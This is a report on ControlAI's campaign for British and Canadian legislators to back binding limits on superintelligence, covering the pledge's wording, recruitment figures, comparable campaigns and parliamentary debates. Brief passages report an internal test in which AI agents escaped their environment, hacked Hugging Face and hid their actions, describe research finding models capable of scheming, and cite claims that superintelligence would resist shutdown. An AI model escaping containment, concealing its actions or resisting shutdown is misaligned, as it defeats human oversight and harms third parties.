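# Legislators outside the United States who have endorsed binding limits on superintelligence

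## What the pledges ask for and what a backbench legislator can do

Since late 2024, members of parliaments in Britain, Canada, Germany and elsewhere have publicly called for legal limits on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at most tasks. Such AI was still hypothetical in October 2026, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing by Elizabeth Rough (2026). Several companies are trying to build it, and the legislators want governments to regulate or forbid that work.

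The main organiser is ControlAI, a non-profit led by Andrea Miotti. Its staff brief legislators on the danger and ask them to support a short campaign statement under their own names. Many of those who agree are backbenchers, members of parliament with no post in government or on the opposition front bench. Others are peers, who sit in the unelected House of Lords, or members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They can speak and propose changes to the law, but they do not decide what the government does.

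### How the campaigns define superintelligence

The Canadian version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* has the most explicit definition of superintelligence. It describes superintelligent systems as able to "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The British version uses the term without defining it.

The Canadian definition is based on what a system could do to a state, but researchers more often define superintelligence by ability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, defines it as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". ControlAI has used a looser phrase, "more intelligent than all of humanity combined", on its website.

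This definition appeals to politicians because it doesn't require a way to measure intelligence, and it lets them favour strict limits without opposing AI in hospitals or laboratories. The British text includes a sentence praising specialised AI to make this distinction. But the definition also settles, by wording alone, the disputed question of whether superintelligence can be controlled. Someone who expects engineers to learn how to control extremely capable AI could sign in good conscience, because AI that stays under control falls outside the definition, however intelligent it is.

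Developers also may not know whether a system can escape oversight until they have built it, so a law that relied on this test alone would apply too late. For this reason, ControlAI's draft British bill, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which has a similar definition, also controls "precursors" such as computing power and the automation of AI research.

### Why some scientists expect control to fail

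The worry starts from how little developers understand the systems they build. Engineers train modern AI on data instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, and they cannot fully predict what a trained system will be able to do. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whose endorsement ControlAI printed beside the Canadian statement, argues that nobody knows how to keep control of AI vastly more capable than humans. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, argued in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* in the summer of 2026 that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would resist shutdown, improve itself and copy itself. A country that built one in the hope of gaining a weapon would, he wrote, have an adversary on its own soil.

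Sobel could point to an internal test that summer in which AI agents running on an OpenAI model escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a machine-learning company. They also took steps to hide what they had done, as Rough recounts. The incident is good evidence that containment can fail with existing systems, but weaker evidence that nobody could stop a far more capable one. Rough notes continuing debate over whether superintelligence is possible and whether people could control it.

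The campaign statements rely for authority on a single sentence from May 2023, in which hundreds of scientists and executives declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed, namely Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but nobody from Meta's leadership did.

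The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement doesn't mention superintelligence, regulation or a ban. The British campaign statement stays close to its wording. In the Canadian one, experts warn of an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war", which turns a statement about priorities into a comparison of dangers, though the Center did much the same in the headline of its press release. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed while running leading AI companies, so their names support the campaign's premise that the risk is serious, but not its remedy.

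### Three demands of rising strength

The mildest demand is to replace companies' voluntary safety commitments with binding regulation, meaning legal rules backed by penalties. Developers could keep building more powerful systems as long as they met the conditions. The British pledge makes this demand. Its signatories agree that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and call on the UK to honour a promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

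A national prohibition would go further and make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate superintelligence in one country, regardless of any safety measures. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* would create such a ban, which it describes as "a first step toward an international agreement".

The strongest demand is for an international agreement in which states promise not to build superintelligence and accept checks on whether they comply. Supporters argue that a British ban would not be enough, because a system that nobody controls would threaten every country wherever it was built. Canadian signatories ask their government to negotiate such an agreement on the principle of "trust but verify". Andrea Miotti (2026), in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, describes how a coalition of countries could enforce a ban, including through inspections, shared monitoring and sanctions, and takes nuclear non-proliferation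 treaties as a model.

Signing the first of these demands does not commit a legislator to the others. A British legislator can think superintelligence is dangerous and want the government to regulate its developers but still oppose a ban, perhaps because they believe strict rules would be enough or fear that a ban would only move the work abroad. Sobel described more than 125 British parliamentarians as recognising a security threat and supporting binding regulation, and announced his bill for a ban as a separate step of his own. It would be a mistake to count all of those parliamentarians as supporters of a ban. The Canadian signatories have endorsed an international ban, but their text does not call for a Canadian statute.

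David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal, wrote in his endorsement of the Canadian campaign that developers could not yet comply with any effective regulation because they do not understand what they are building. If he is right, effective regulation would be close to a prohibition, since it would halt the most advanced projects until the science advanced enough for developers to comply. Few politicians who endorse "binding regulation" are likely to have that in mind, and the British statement is also compatible with much lighter rules.

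### From a signature to a rebellion

Signing a pledge takes a legislator little effort. ControlAI asks supporters in Britain and Canada to send an email, then displays their names and faces on its website. The signature creates no legal duty, and signatories face no penalty if they later lose interest.

A parliamentary question takes a little more effort and obliges a minister to reply on the record, though it is much better at revealing the government's position than at changing it. In October 2025 a member of the Lords asked what powers the government was considering over superintelligent AI that threatened national security. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied on 12 November that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence but that "the possibility of their development must be taken seriously" (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).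 An MP asked a similar question in the Commons, and on 3 December the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, opened his answer with the same sentence.

In a debate, legislators can make their own demands, which can be stronger than anything they have signed. In a Lords debate on 8 January 2026, one peer urged the government to recognise superintelligence publicly as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international agreement against it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The last two requests go well beyond the British campaign statement.

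Tabling an amendment means proposing legal text as a change to a bill already before parliament. The government has usually found time for that bill already, so the amendment's author doesn't have to. But the amendment has to fit the bill's subject, and it needs a majority to pass. Sobel and more than ten other MPs tried this with a cybersecurity bill. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* would have let a minister order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency, and it included the campaign's definition of superintelligence.

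A legislator who wants a new law can sponsor a private member's bill, which is a bill from someone who is not a minister. This takes drafting, allies and a place in a crowded timetable. Voting against the party line is riskier for the legislator's career. Party managers, known as whips, tell members how to vote, and an MP who defies them on an important matter can lose the prospect of promotion or even be expelled from the parliamentary party. Signing the British campaign statement does not commit a legislator to either step.

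### The ten minute rule

UK Parliament's *Private Members' bills* describes three ways an MP can introduce a private member's bill. The first is a ballot near the start of each parliamentary session, which is in effect a lottery for debating time. The second is presentation, in which the MP formally introduces the bill without a speech. The third is the ten minute rule, which lets a backbencher make a speech to a well-attended House.

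The Hansard Society's *What is a Ten Minute Rule Bill?* explains how an MP can introduce one. There is one slot each Tuesday and Wednesday, straight after ministers have answered questions, and the whips divide the slots among the parties in proportion to their seats. The MP gives notice between five and fifteen sitting days ahead. On the day, the MP has ten minutes to make the case without interruption, and one opponent may reply for about as long. The bill is then introduced without a vote unless someone objects, in which case the House votes on whether to allow it. Once it is introduced, the MP names a date for second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles. The text need not be finished at this stage, but the bill must be printed before it can go any further.

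So an unopposed introduction does not show that the House supports a bill. It shows that nobody thought it worth forcing a vote.

Most ten minute rule bills stall at second reading because there is no time left for them. Private members' bills take priority over government business on only thirteen Fridays in a session, and ballot bills go first on the first seven of those. The Institute for Government counted 2,516 private members' bills of all kinds introduced by MPs and peers between 2010 and 2024. Five ten minute rule bills became law in that period, and three-quarters of the private members' bills that passed had come through the Commons ballot.

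In the same figures, more than half of the bills that received a second reading and secured a date for detailed scrutiny in committee became law. The main obstacle is getting debated, and ministers can make that much easier because the Leader of the House, a member of the government, can provide extra Fridays for debate. A backbencher's bill to prohibit superintelligence therefore has little chance of passing unless ministers help it. More realistically, it can put a detailed proposal in front of them and make them respond. UK Parliament's own guide describes ten minute rule bills as often a chance to voice an opinion "rather than a serious attempt to get a bill passed".

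### The promise behind the British pledge

Britain had a claim to leadership on AI safety before ControlAI's campaign began. On 1 and 2 November 2023, its government hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and that "unintended issues of control" could be one of the causes. They agreed to study the risks together and to develop policies that might differ by country. The declaration set no binding rules and does not contain the words "superintelligence" or "extinction". That year Britain also founded the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, to test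 new models before and after their release.

The following summer, the Labour Party (2024) made the promise that British signatories invoke. In its manifesto for the 2024 general election, it promised to make AI safe to develop and use through "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The same sentence also promises a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes, and it appears in a passage about innovation and economic growth. Labour did not mention superintelligence or human extinction there.

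ControlAI's campaign statement slightly changes the promise in Labour's manifesto. Labour promised to regulate companies, but the statement describes a promise by "the UK" to regulate AI systems. Neither change distorts the original much. Labour did promise binding rules for the most advanced developers, so the campaign is entitled to quote it, but the party never promised to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

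The commitment softened soon after Labour took office. The King's Speech, which the government writes and the monarch reads out, sets out the laws ministers plan for the coming session. In *The King's Speech 2024*, delivered on 17 July, the new government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful AI models. In the previous sentence, on workers' rights, it said it "will legislate". The speech contained more than 35 bills, but Reuters reported in *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024) that the government had "stopped short of proposing any specific laws" on AI.

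Ministers also did not explain what the requirements would be. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, found no detail in the speech or the accompanying official notes. The best clue came in February 2024, when Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, spoke of a statutory code that would oblige AI companies to share information about their testing. Such a code would have been binding, but far short of a prohibition.

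Rough reported that by October 2026 the government had introduced no legislation of the kind the manifesto described. It had taken powers under the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harm from illegal AI-generated content, but had not yet used them. In July 2026, a minister who was asked in the Lords about AI legislation pointed to a bill on "regulation for growth", meant to help the country seize the opportunities of AI, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

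The missing bill was useful to ControlAI because legislators could sign without taking a position on banning anything. A Labour backbencher who signed was asking the government to carry out a policy that every Labour MP had stood for election on, and a Conservative or Liberal Democrat could press ministers to do what they had said they would.

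## December 2024 to May 2026: how 125 British legislators were recruited and who they were

The statement that British legislators signed is four sentences long. ControlAI has not changed the wording since at least February 2025, so all the signatories agreed to the same text, although they did not all want the same thing from the government.

### What the four sentences commit a signatory to

In the first sentence, ControlAI correctly reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". A legislator who thought they were all wrong could still sign this sentence honestly, because it makes no claim about whether the risk is real. García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with British parliamentarians, explains the advantage of quoting authorities in *What We Learned from Briefing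 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). If she tells a politician that AI might cause human extinction, she expects them to ask how, and she then has to prove it. If she instead hands over the list of people who signed the 2023 declaration, the politician reads the names and starts to wonder what worried them.

According to the second sentence, specialised AI, such as systems for science and medicine, helps growth, innovation and public services, which hardly any politician would dispute.

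The third is the strongest: "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." The signatories make this claim in their own name. They use "would", although "could" would have been easier to defend, and make no exception for a system that its makers control or that belongs to an ally. But the sentence is about security and doesn't mention extinction, so a peer who worries mainly about cyberattacks could agree with it, as could one who dislikes Britain's dependence on American technology companies.

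In the statement's last sentence, signatories agree that Britain "can secure the benefits and mitigate the risks of AI" by keeping its promise of binding regulation, which Labour made in its 2024 manifesto. They do not have to agree on which systems the rules should cover, who should enforce them, what the penalties should be or when the law should pass. The statement contains no call for an international agreement or a ban.

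The last two sentences are hard to reconcile. If superintelligence would compromise security in every case, only rules that stop companies from building it would remove the danger, not rules that let them build it under supervision. ControlAI's staff draw that conclusion. In December 2025 Miotti told the Epoch Times that countries should prohibit the development of superintelligence (Friedman, 2025, *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*). ControlAI also offers the public a tool for emailing their MP to call for legislation prohibiting it, a request that goes further than the statement MPs are asked to sign.

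In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez writes that supporters first signed a statement about the problem, and that conversations moved on to the case for a prohibition as they came to understand it. Some signatories went on to call for a prohibition publicly.

### From a cold email to a signature

Most of the figures on the campaign come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a 2026 evaluation that lgonza posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. ControlAI had between nine and fifteen employees over the period, and about three of them worked on British legislators. They started with no contacts in Parliament. Their method had five steps: a cold approach, a briefing, a request to sign, a public statement by the legislator, and some action in Parliament.

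García Martínez began by looking for politicians with a known interest in AI. This was slow, so she also wrote to politicians who had shown no interest, and more of them replied than she had expected. MPs usually have three to five staff, who spend most of their time on constituents' problems, and some peers have no staff. Unanswered emails had therefore often just been buried under newer ones. She kept following up, and reports that nobody became angry and some thanked her. At the end of each meeting, she tried to ask whether a colleague might also be interested.

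A briefing took about 45 minutes, and two ControlAI staff usually attended. García Martínez estimated that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians she met in the first months were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using ChatGPT for simple tasks such as help with a speech, so she avoided technical terms. After showing the 2023 declaration, she explained how little developers understand about the systems they train. To show that this could cause trouble, she described a 2024 experiment in which Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found leading models capable of scheming. Then she compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that their products are safe before the public uses them.

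She also brought newspaper articles and a poll. YouGov had surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI on 16 and 17 January 2025, and TIME's *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* reported that 87% would back a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. Sixty per cent favoured banning the development of AI "smarter than human", a stronger measure than ControlAI was asking legislators to endorse.

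Some politicians suspected that technology executives were exaggerating the power of their products to attract investors. García Martínez answered that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the risks, and that some employees of AI companies had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same. This is a good reply, though it shows only that the warnings are sincere, not that they are correct. A member of staff thought ChatGPT was useful only for mediocre chicken recipes. One parliamentarian was sure that a company's board would stop any project with unacceptable risks.

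ControlAI asked legislators to sign its statement after briefing them. When it first showed the statement to a few MPs and staff, they all predicted that "nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it". García Martínez sometimes feared they were right, and takes the hundred or more signatures that followed as a lesson in not giving in to early feedback. But "extinction" appears only in the sentence reporting what other people have said. The early critics might have been right about a statement in which legislators themselves said that AI could kill everyone.

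ControlAI wanted public signatures to create what García Martínez calls common knowledge, meaning that legislators know about the danger and also know that their colleagues do. An MP who is privately worried may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, but that risk is smaller once the MP sees a former defence secretary and a bishop on the list. This would make the first signatures the hardest to get, and García Martínez says they were. She found that after 40 or 50 signatures, existing supporters made introductions and new meetings became easier to arrange.

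Signing also gave legislators something to do. One interrupted a briefing to complain, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." García Martínez has since tried to mention practical steps earlier in conversations.

Fewer legislators went on to speak publicly or act in Parliament. By lgonza's count, ControlAI's briefings had led to 20 public statements on extinction risk from superintelligence by May 2026. Even if each came from a different signatory, fewer than one in six of the 125 had made one. The main parliamentary actions by then were two debates in the House of Lords and Sobel's amendment to the cybersecurity bill.

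ControlAI also worked through voters. Its mailing list had more than 200,000 subscribers, about a quarter of them in Britain, and the British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails to politicians. ControlAI's staff credit these emails with 5 to 10 signatures. Their effect was probably slightly larger, since García Martínez says they made the subject more prominent for MPs, some of whom may have accepted a meeting because of them, but they cannot account for most of the 125 signatures.

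### What the conversion rate measures

lgonza reports that about 48.5% of the legislators who met ControlAI without already supporting its campaign went on to sign. The figure also excludes people who signed by email without a meeting. Excluding both groups makes sense for measuring how persuasive a briefing is. The rate is high for a 45-minute conversation about a subject that most of the audience knew little about.

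The 48.5% rate does not account for all the signatures. According to lgonza, the 125 signatories "came from 160+ meetings". If there were exactly 160 meetings, each with a different uncommitted legislator, 48.5% of them would be about 78 people, leaving 47 signatories who must have joined in some other way. Constituents' emails account for up to ten. The rest may have replied to an email from ControlAI, followed a colleague, or decided before their meeting. The true number of meetings was somewhat above 160, which would shrink the gap, but some may have been second conversations with the same person, which would widen it.

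García Martínez's figures also suggest that many people signed without a briefing from her. Between September 2024 and February 2026 she gave 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians in person and 14 to their staff alone. About 22% of these, or 31, were for devolved legislatures, and 32 devolved legislators had signed by May. Either almost every devolved legislator she met signed, or a good number signed without meeting her.

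The larger omission is the legislators who never met ControlAI. A legislator who sets aside 45 minutes to hear about the dangers of AI is probably more open to the message than one who ignores the email. Andrea Miotti (2026) writes in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that the British campaign started with "cold outreach to all lawmakers". Britain has around 1,700 lawmakers across its parliaments and assemblies. If ControlAI did write to all of them, fewer than one in ten accepted a meeting and about 7% signed. ControlAI has not published how many it approached, how many refused or why, so outsiders cannot tell how many disagreed and how many never saw the message.

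The rate also rose over time. In May 2025, after more than 70 briefings, García Martínez reported that one in three lawmakers had signed, while Miotti's report for the period up to January 2026 gives about one in two. For the overall rate to rise that far, later meetings must have gone much better than early ones, or some of the first politicians she met must have signed months afterwards. Both would fit her account of a campaign that became easier as the list grew, but also the simpler explanation that AI was increasingly in the news. García Martínez mentions two outside causes, the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development.

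Neither ControlAI nor lgonza has a comparison group of similar legislators who received no briefing. lgonza concedes that some signatories might have reached the same views on their own. Still, it seems unlikely that many would have signed this particular text without being asked.

### From 16 names to the announcement of December 2025

The press first covered the statement on 6 February 2025, when TIME reported that 16 lawmakers from both main parties had signed it. Miotti told the magazine that ministers were neglecting their promises "for the shiny attraction of growth". At that time he asked for "narrow, targeted, surgical AI regulation" of the most powerful models, and said that nobody should pursue superintelligence until they knew how to prove it safe.

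The large publicity push came ten months later. On 8 December 2025, *Scores of parliamentarians push for curbs on most powerful AI* (Booth, 2025) reported in the Guardian that more than 100 parliamentarians wanted binding rules. *More than 100 UK lawmakers call for AI regulation* (Hersey, 2025) reported that ControlAI announced the total the next day and called the group the first such coalition in the world. That claim may well be true. A search by lgonza for earlier examples in Britain, the United States, Canada and the European Union found only one sitting legislator who had publicly acknowledged an extinction risk from AI, the American congressman Ted Lieu, but it did not cover every country.

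Viscount Camrose, a Conservative former minister for AI, and Lord Browne of Ladyton, a Labour former defence secretary, attracted most of the attention. Other well-known signatories were Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative environment minister; Sir John Whittingdale, a former culture secretary; Baroness Kidron, who campaigns for children's safety online; and Steven Croft, the bishop of Oxford.

The statement is broad enough for its supporters to want different policies. *Parliamentarians call for AI regulation*, a news item from the Christian campaigning charity CARE, collected several of their comments to reporters. Browne thought superintelligent AI would be the most dangerous technology since nuclear weapons. Goldsmith wanted Britain to champion an international agreement prohibiting superintelligence "until we know what we are dealing with and how to contain it". Croft asked for a watchdog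 over public-sector use of AI and minimum testing standards for AI companies, and his worries included children's mental health and damage to the environment. Goldsmith's demand goes far beyond the statement. Croft's testing standards are close to it, but his watchdog would deal mostly with existing AI systems.

Luciana Berger, a Labour peer, signed later. By July 2026 she was "leading the charge" for the campaign, according to Ahmed's Fortune column *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (2026). She told Ahmed that success would mean formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, with guardrails, and serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities. These aims are compatible, but MPs who want Britain to build more AI could easily disagree with MPs who want the world to stop at some point over the details of a law.

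The government responded in December through a spokesperson for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, who told the Epoch Times that "AI is already regulated in the UK", that the country's laws needed to be ready for the challenges and opportunities of AI, and that this position had not changed. CARE quoted the same reply. It was about AI in general, although the signatories had asked about a handful of the most powerful systems. It included no date for the promised bill and no view on superintelligence.

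The Epoch Times also had to correct its article, which originally described Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as supporters of ControlAI's campaign. They had signed only the 2023 declaration that ControlAI cites. The mistake is easy to make because the campaign statement opens with what Nobel Prize winners and AI scientists have said.

New signatures slowed after early December 2025, although García Martínez wrote in February 2026 that the message was "spreading faster and faster", by which she meant speeches, questions and newspaper articles as well as support. If a third of the politicians she had met by mid-May 2025 had signed, the list then had perhaps two dozen names. It passed 100 in early December, a gain of about eleven a month. It had 125 names on 5 May 2026, a gain of at most five a month, and at the end of July Ahmed still gave the total as "more than 125". ControlAI's staff were by then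 spending time on debates and an amendment, which may be a better use of it. They may also have run short of legislators who were easy to persuade.

### Who the 125 were

ControlAI reported 125 supporters on 5 May 2026, two days before Scotland and Wales elected new legislatures. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in devolved legislatures. ControlAI's website list in mid-May named 120 different people, with one MP entered twice. It included all 32 devolved members, so the missing five must be MPs or peers. The shares below use the published names.

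| Legislature | Seats | Published signatories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| House of Commons | 650 | 44 | 6.8% |
| House of Lords | about 800 | 44 | about 5.5% |
| Scottish Parliament | 129 | 16 | 12.4% |
| Welsh Senedd (before the 2026 election) | 60 | 9 | 15% |
| Northern Ireland Assembly | 90 | 7 | 7.8% |

Adding the five missing names would raise the Commons and Lords figures by less than half a percentage point each. Support was proportionally strongest in Scotland and Wales, whose legislatures cannot regulate AI companies in the way the statement asks. Members there can endorse the statement and raise the subject, but the promised law would have to pass at Westminster.

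The evaluation puts the overall share at about 8.9% of all parliamentarians, which is higher than the seat totals support. The five legislatures together have roughly 1,730 members, so 125 signatories make up 7.2%. The Lords has no fixed size, but the share stays between 7.0 and 7.4% for any number of peers from 750 to 850. lgonza does not show the calculation, but dividing all 125 signatories by about 1,400, roughly the number of MPs and peers alone, gives 8.9%. If that is what happened, the calculation includes the 32 devolved signatories but omits the 279 seats in their legislatures. The 93 signatories at Westminster make up about 6.4% of its members.

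ControlAI calls the group cross-party but does not publish the legislators' parties. The breakdown below therefore lists MPs and devolved members by the party for which they last won their seats, and peers by the group with which they sit. The numbers for peers are approximate because peers move between groups more freely.

| Party or group | MPs | Peers | Devolved members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 25 | 8 | 6 |
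| Conservative | 3 | 17 | 2 |
| Scottish National Party | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| Green parties | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Plaid Cymru (Welsh nationalist) | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Liberal Democrat | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| SDLP (Irish nationalist) | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Alliance (Northern Ireland) | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| People Before Profit | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bishops, crossbench and unaffiliated peers | 0 | 15 | 0 |

The list includes members of nine parties. John McDonnell, from the left of the Labour Party, and Sir Desmond Swayne, from the right of the Conservatives, both signed, though they share few other causes. But support in the Commons varies widely by party. The Scottish National Party, Plaid Cymru, the Greens, the SDLP and Alliance won 20 seats between them at the 2024 election, and 15 of those 20 MPs signed, including all four from Plaid Cymru and all four Greens elected that year. Of the other 630 MPs, 29 signed.

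Labour supplied more than half of the Commons signatories, but it had won 411 seats, and only about 6% of its MPs signed a statement asking the government to keep Labour's own promise. Three of 121 Conservative MPs and one of 72 Liberal Democrats signed, but nobody from Reform UK did. Conservatives are the largest group among the signatories in the Lords, and many of them are former ministers with no prospect of further promotion.

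García Martínez says she noticed little difference between parties in her meetings, and that a politician's background mattered more, such as having studied computer science or worked on environmental problems that many countries must solve together. That could help to explain the Greens' support, although a simpler reason may be that four MPs can easily discuss a campaign and decide on it together. Her impression also comes only from people who agreed to meet her, so it doesn't show that members of every party were equally willing.

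What the campaign could achieve depends more on this distribution than on the total. A government with a large majority can ignore the smaller parties. It would find it harder to ignore a hundred of its own MPs, but ControlAI had the support of 25.

### How the campaign compares with eight others

To judge whether 125 signatures in 16 months is a lot, lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, chosen for variety in method, size and political context. They estimated how many people each campaign signed up, how long it took and how many staff worked on it. The annual rates below are either lgonza's or calculated directly from those estimates.

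| Campaign | What supporters did | Number and period | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Signed a statement on superintelligence | 125 parliamentarians, 16 months | 94 |
| Zero Hour | Backed the Climate and Nature Bill | 192 MPs and 54 peers, about 5.5 years | 45 |
| People's Pledge | Backed a referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs, about 12 months | 87 |
| The Big Ask (Friends of the Earth) | Signed a parliamentary motion for a climate law | 412 MPs, 3.5 years | 118 |
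| Conservative Environment Network | Joined a group with broad principles | 130 or more at its peak, 15 years | about 9 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Signed open letters | about 50 MPs, about 3 years | about 17 |
| Results UK | Joined all-party groups on development | 375 or more, 40 years | about 9 |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | Signed an online pledge | 1,152 local councillors, about 2 months | not comparable |
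| Greenpeace Climate Vote | Promised to vote with the climate in mind | 223,737 voters, about 12 months | not comparable |

The evaluation concludes that ControlAI's campaign was among the fastest and most efficient in recent British politics, and that funding it is among the best uses of money for anyone worried about extinction from superintelligence. Its two authors declare a conflict of interest because they belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI also supplied much of the data and could comment on a draft. The authors published their figures to invite criticism, so readers can check the main claims.

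The comparison with Zero Hour is the most important because lgonza considers it the closest match to ControlAI. Zero Hour is also a small organisation that asks individual parliamentarians to back a specific position in public. Counting only MPs and peers, ControlAI recruited about 70 people a year and Zero Hour 45. ControlAI's overall rate is twice Zero Hour's, but its total includes 32 members of devolved legislatures, while Zero Hour's includes only MPs and peers. Among MPs alone, who vote in the Commons, both campaigns recruited about 35 a year.

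The choice of dates also makes ControlAI's recruitment look faster. lgonza counts from December 2024, but García Martínez writes that she began briefing parliamentarians and asking for their support in September 2024, and did so systematically from November. Counting from September gives 20 months and a rate of 75 a year. Zero Hour's average covers five and a half years, and a campaign probably slows after its first year, once the keenest supporters have joined. Comparing the first 16 months of each campaign would be fairer, but lgonza does not do this.

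Efficiency is even harder to judge. With three staff on the work, ControlAI signed up about 31 parliamentarians per staff member per year, which lgonza states is better than Zero Hour's rate. Yet the evaluation estimates that Zero Hour had one or two parliamentary staff, which would put its rate between 22 and 45. These estimates are too rough to show which was more efficient. ControlAI looks clearly more efficient than the Big Ask, which had ten to twenty people on parliamentary work, but the Big Ask also had to get about 200,000 people to write to their MPs, and 64% of the Commons backed its motion.

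The campaigns also asked for very different things. Signing a motion that the Commons will probably never debate is easy, as lgonza notes, and so is joining an all-party group. The evaluation rates ControlAI's request as "high" in commitment because the subject was new and the regulation controversial. Zero Hour gets the same rating, although its supporters have to back an actual bill, with clauses that opponents can attack. ControlAI's statement seems noticeably easier to sign, because it asks ministers to keep an existing promise and names no particular law. But ControlAI had a harder subject. Parliament had already passed a climate law and adopted a net zero target before Zero Hour began, whereas many of the politicians ControlAI met had never heard of the risk.

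According to the evaluation, ControlAI was the only campaign to start without any of the usual advantages, such as founders with political connections, celebrity supporters or favourable public opinion. The claim about public opinion is doubtful. lgonza counts public opinion as an advantage for the People's Pledge because YouGov had found 61% support for a referendum before that campaign began, but YouGov also found 60% support for outlawing smarter-than-human AI in January 2025, when ControlAI's campaign had hardly started. However, the referendum already had the backing of a sympathetic press and dozens of rebellious MPs, while few voters were thinking about superintelligence.

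All eight comparison campaigns were also well known and fairly successful. That makes ControlAI's similar pace more impressive, but it also means the comparison can't show how often such campaigns fail. The evidence supports a more modest conclusion than the paper's: three people with no connections recruited parliamentarians, most of them new to the subject, about as fast as several established campaigns did. The paper cautions that signatures are not the same as influence on policy.

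### The companies' access to ministers

lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters in government disclosures for October 2024 to December 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is responsible for AI policy, the industry had 314 meetings, nearly five a week, and ControlAI had none. The department's ministers held 8.7 meetings with people from the industry for every one with someone from outside it. Google and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, had 37 meetings there.

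lgonza warns that this is not a like-for-like comparison. Companies concentrate on ministers, while ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers and peers, whose meetings nobody has to disclose. There are also no public figures for conversations with ministers' special advisers or for informal contacts, so the real number of industry meetings was probably higher. And ministers have good reasons to meet companies that they might tax, regulate or hope to attract to Britain. A meeting is not proof that a company got what it wanted.

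According to the figures, most of the people ministers heard from on AI had a commercial interest in it. In the same months, ControlAI was collecting signatures from politicians outside the government. It also briefed the prime minister's office at least once and presented a draft bill there. But 12 AI organisations had hired outside lobbying firms, including Meta, which hired three, and Google, which hired two, and more than 50 organisations had documented access to ministers.

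## December 2025 to summer 2026: the debates at Westminster and the first amendment

On 10 December 2025, two days after the Guardian reported that more than 100 parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement, MPs debated AI safety for 90 minutes. They met in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where nobody can call a vote on the subject. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. In March, a group of MPs proposed giving ministers the power to shut down dangerous AI systems.

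### Ninety minutes in Westminster Hall

Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened the December debate. According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2025), he thanked PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, for helping him prepare. ControlAI's staff watched from the public gallery. Mohamed began with the benefits of AI for hospitals and drug discovery, moved on to cyberattacks and job losses, and finished with "the potential end of the world". He complained that a sandwich faced more regulation than an AI company. He asked for a cross-party AI bill and perhaps a select committee on AI, but did not ask for a ban on superintelligence.

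Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru wanted a global prohibition on superintelligence until people could understand and control it. He challenged the government to bring the United States and China together for another summit like the one at Bletchley Park. Lake is one of ControlAI's signatories. Mohamed had apparently not signed by May 2026, since ControlAI's published list then included no MPs elected as independents.

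Fifteen MPs spoke before the minister. Seven of them mentioned superintelligence, existential risk or technology that people could not control, but only Mohamed and Lake gave the subject more than a few sentences. The others talked about chatbots that give suicide advice, deepfakes, fraud and pirated novels. Mark Sewards, a Labour MP, described an AI copy of himself that he had offered to constituents but shut down that month because it created more work than it saved.

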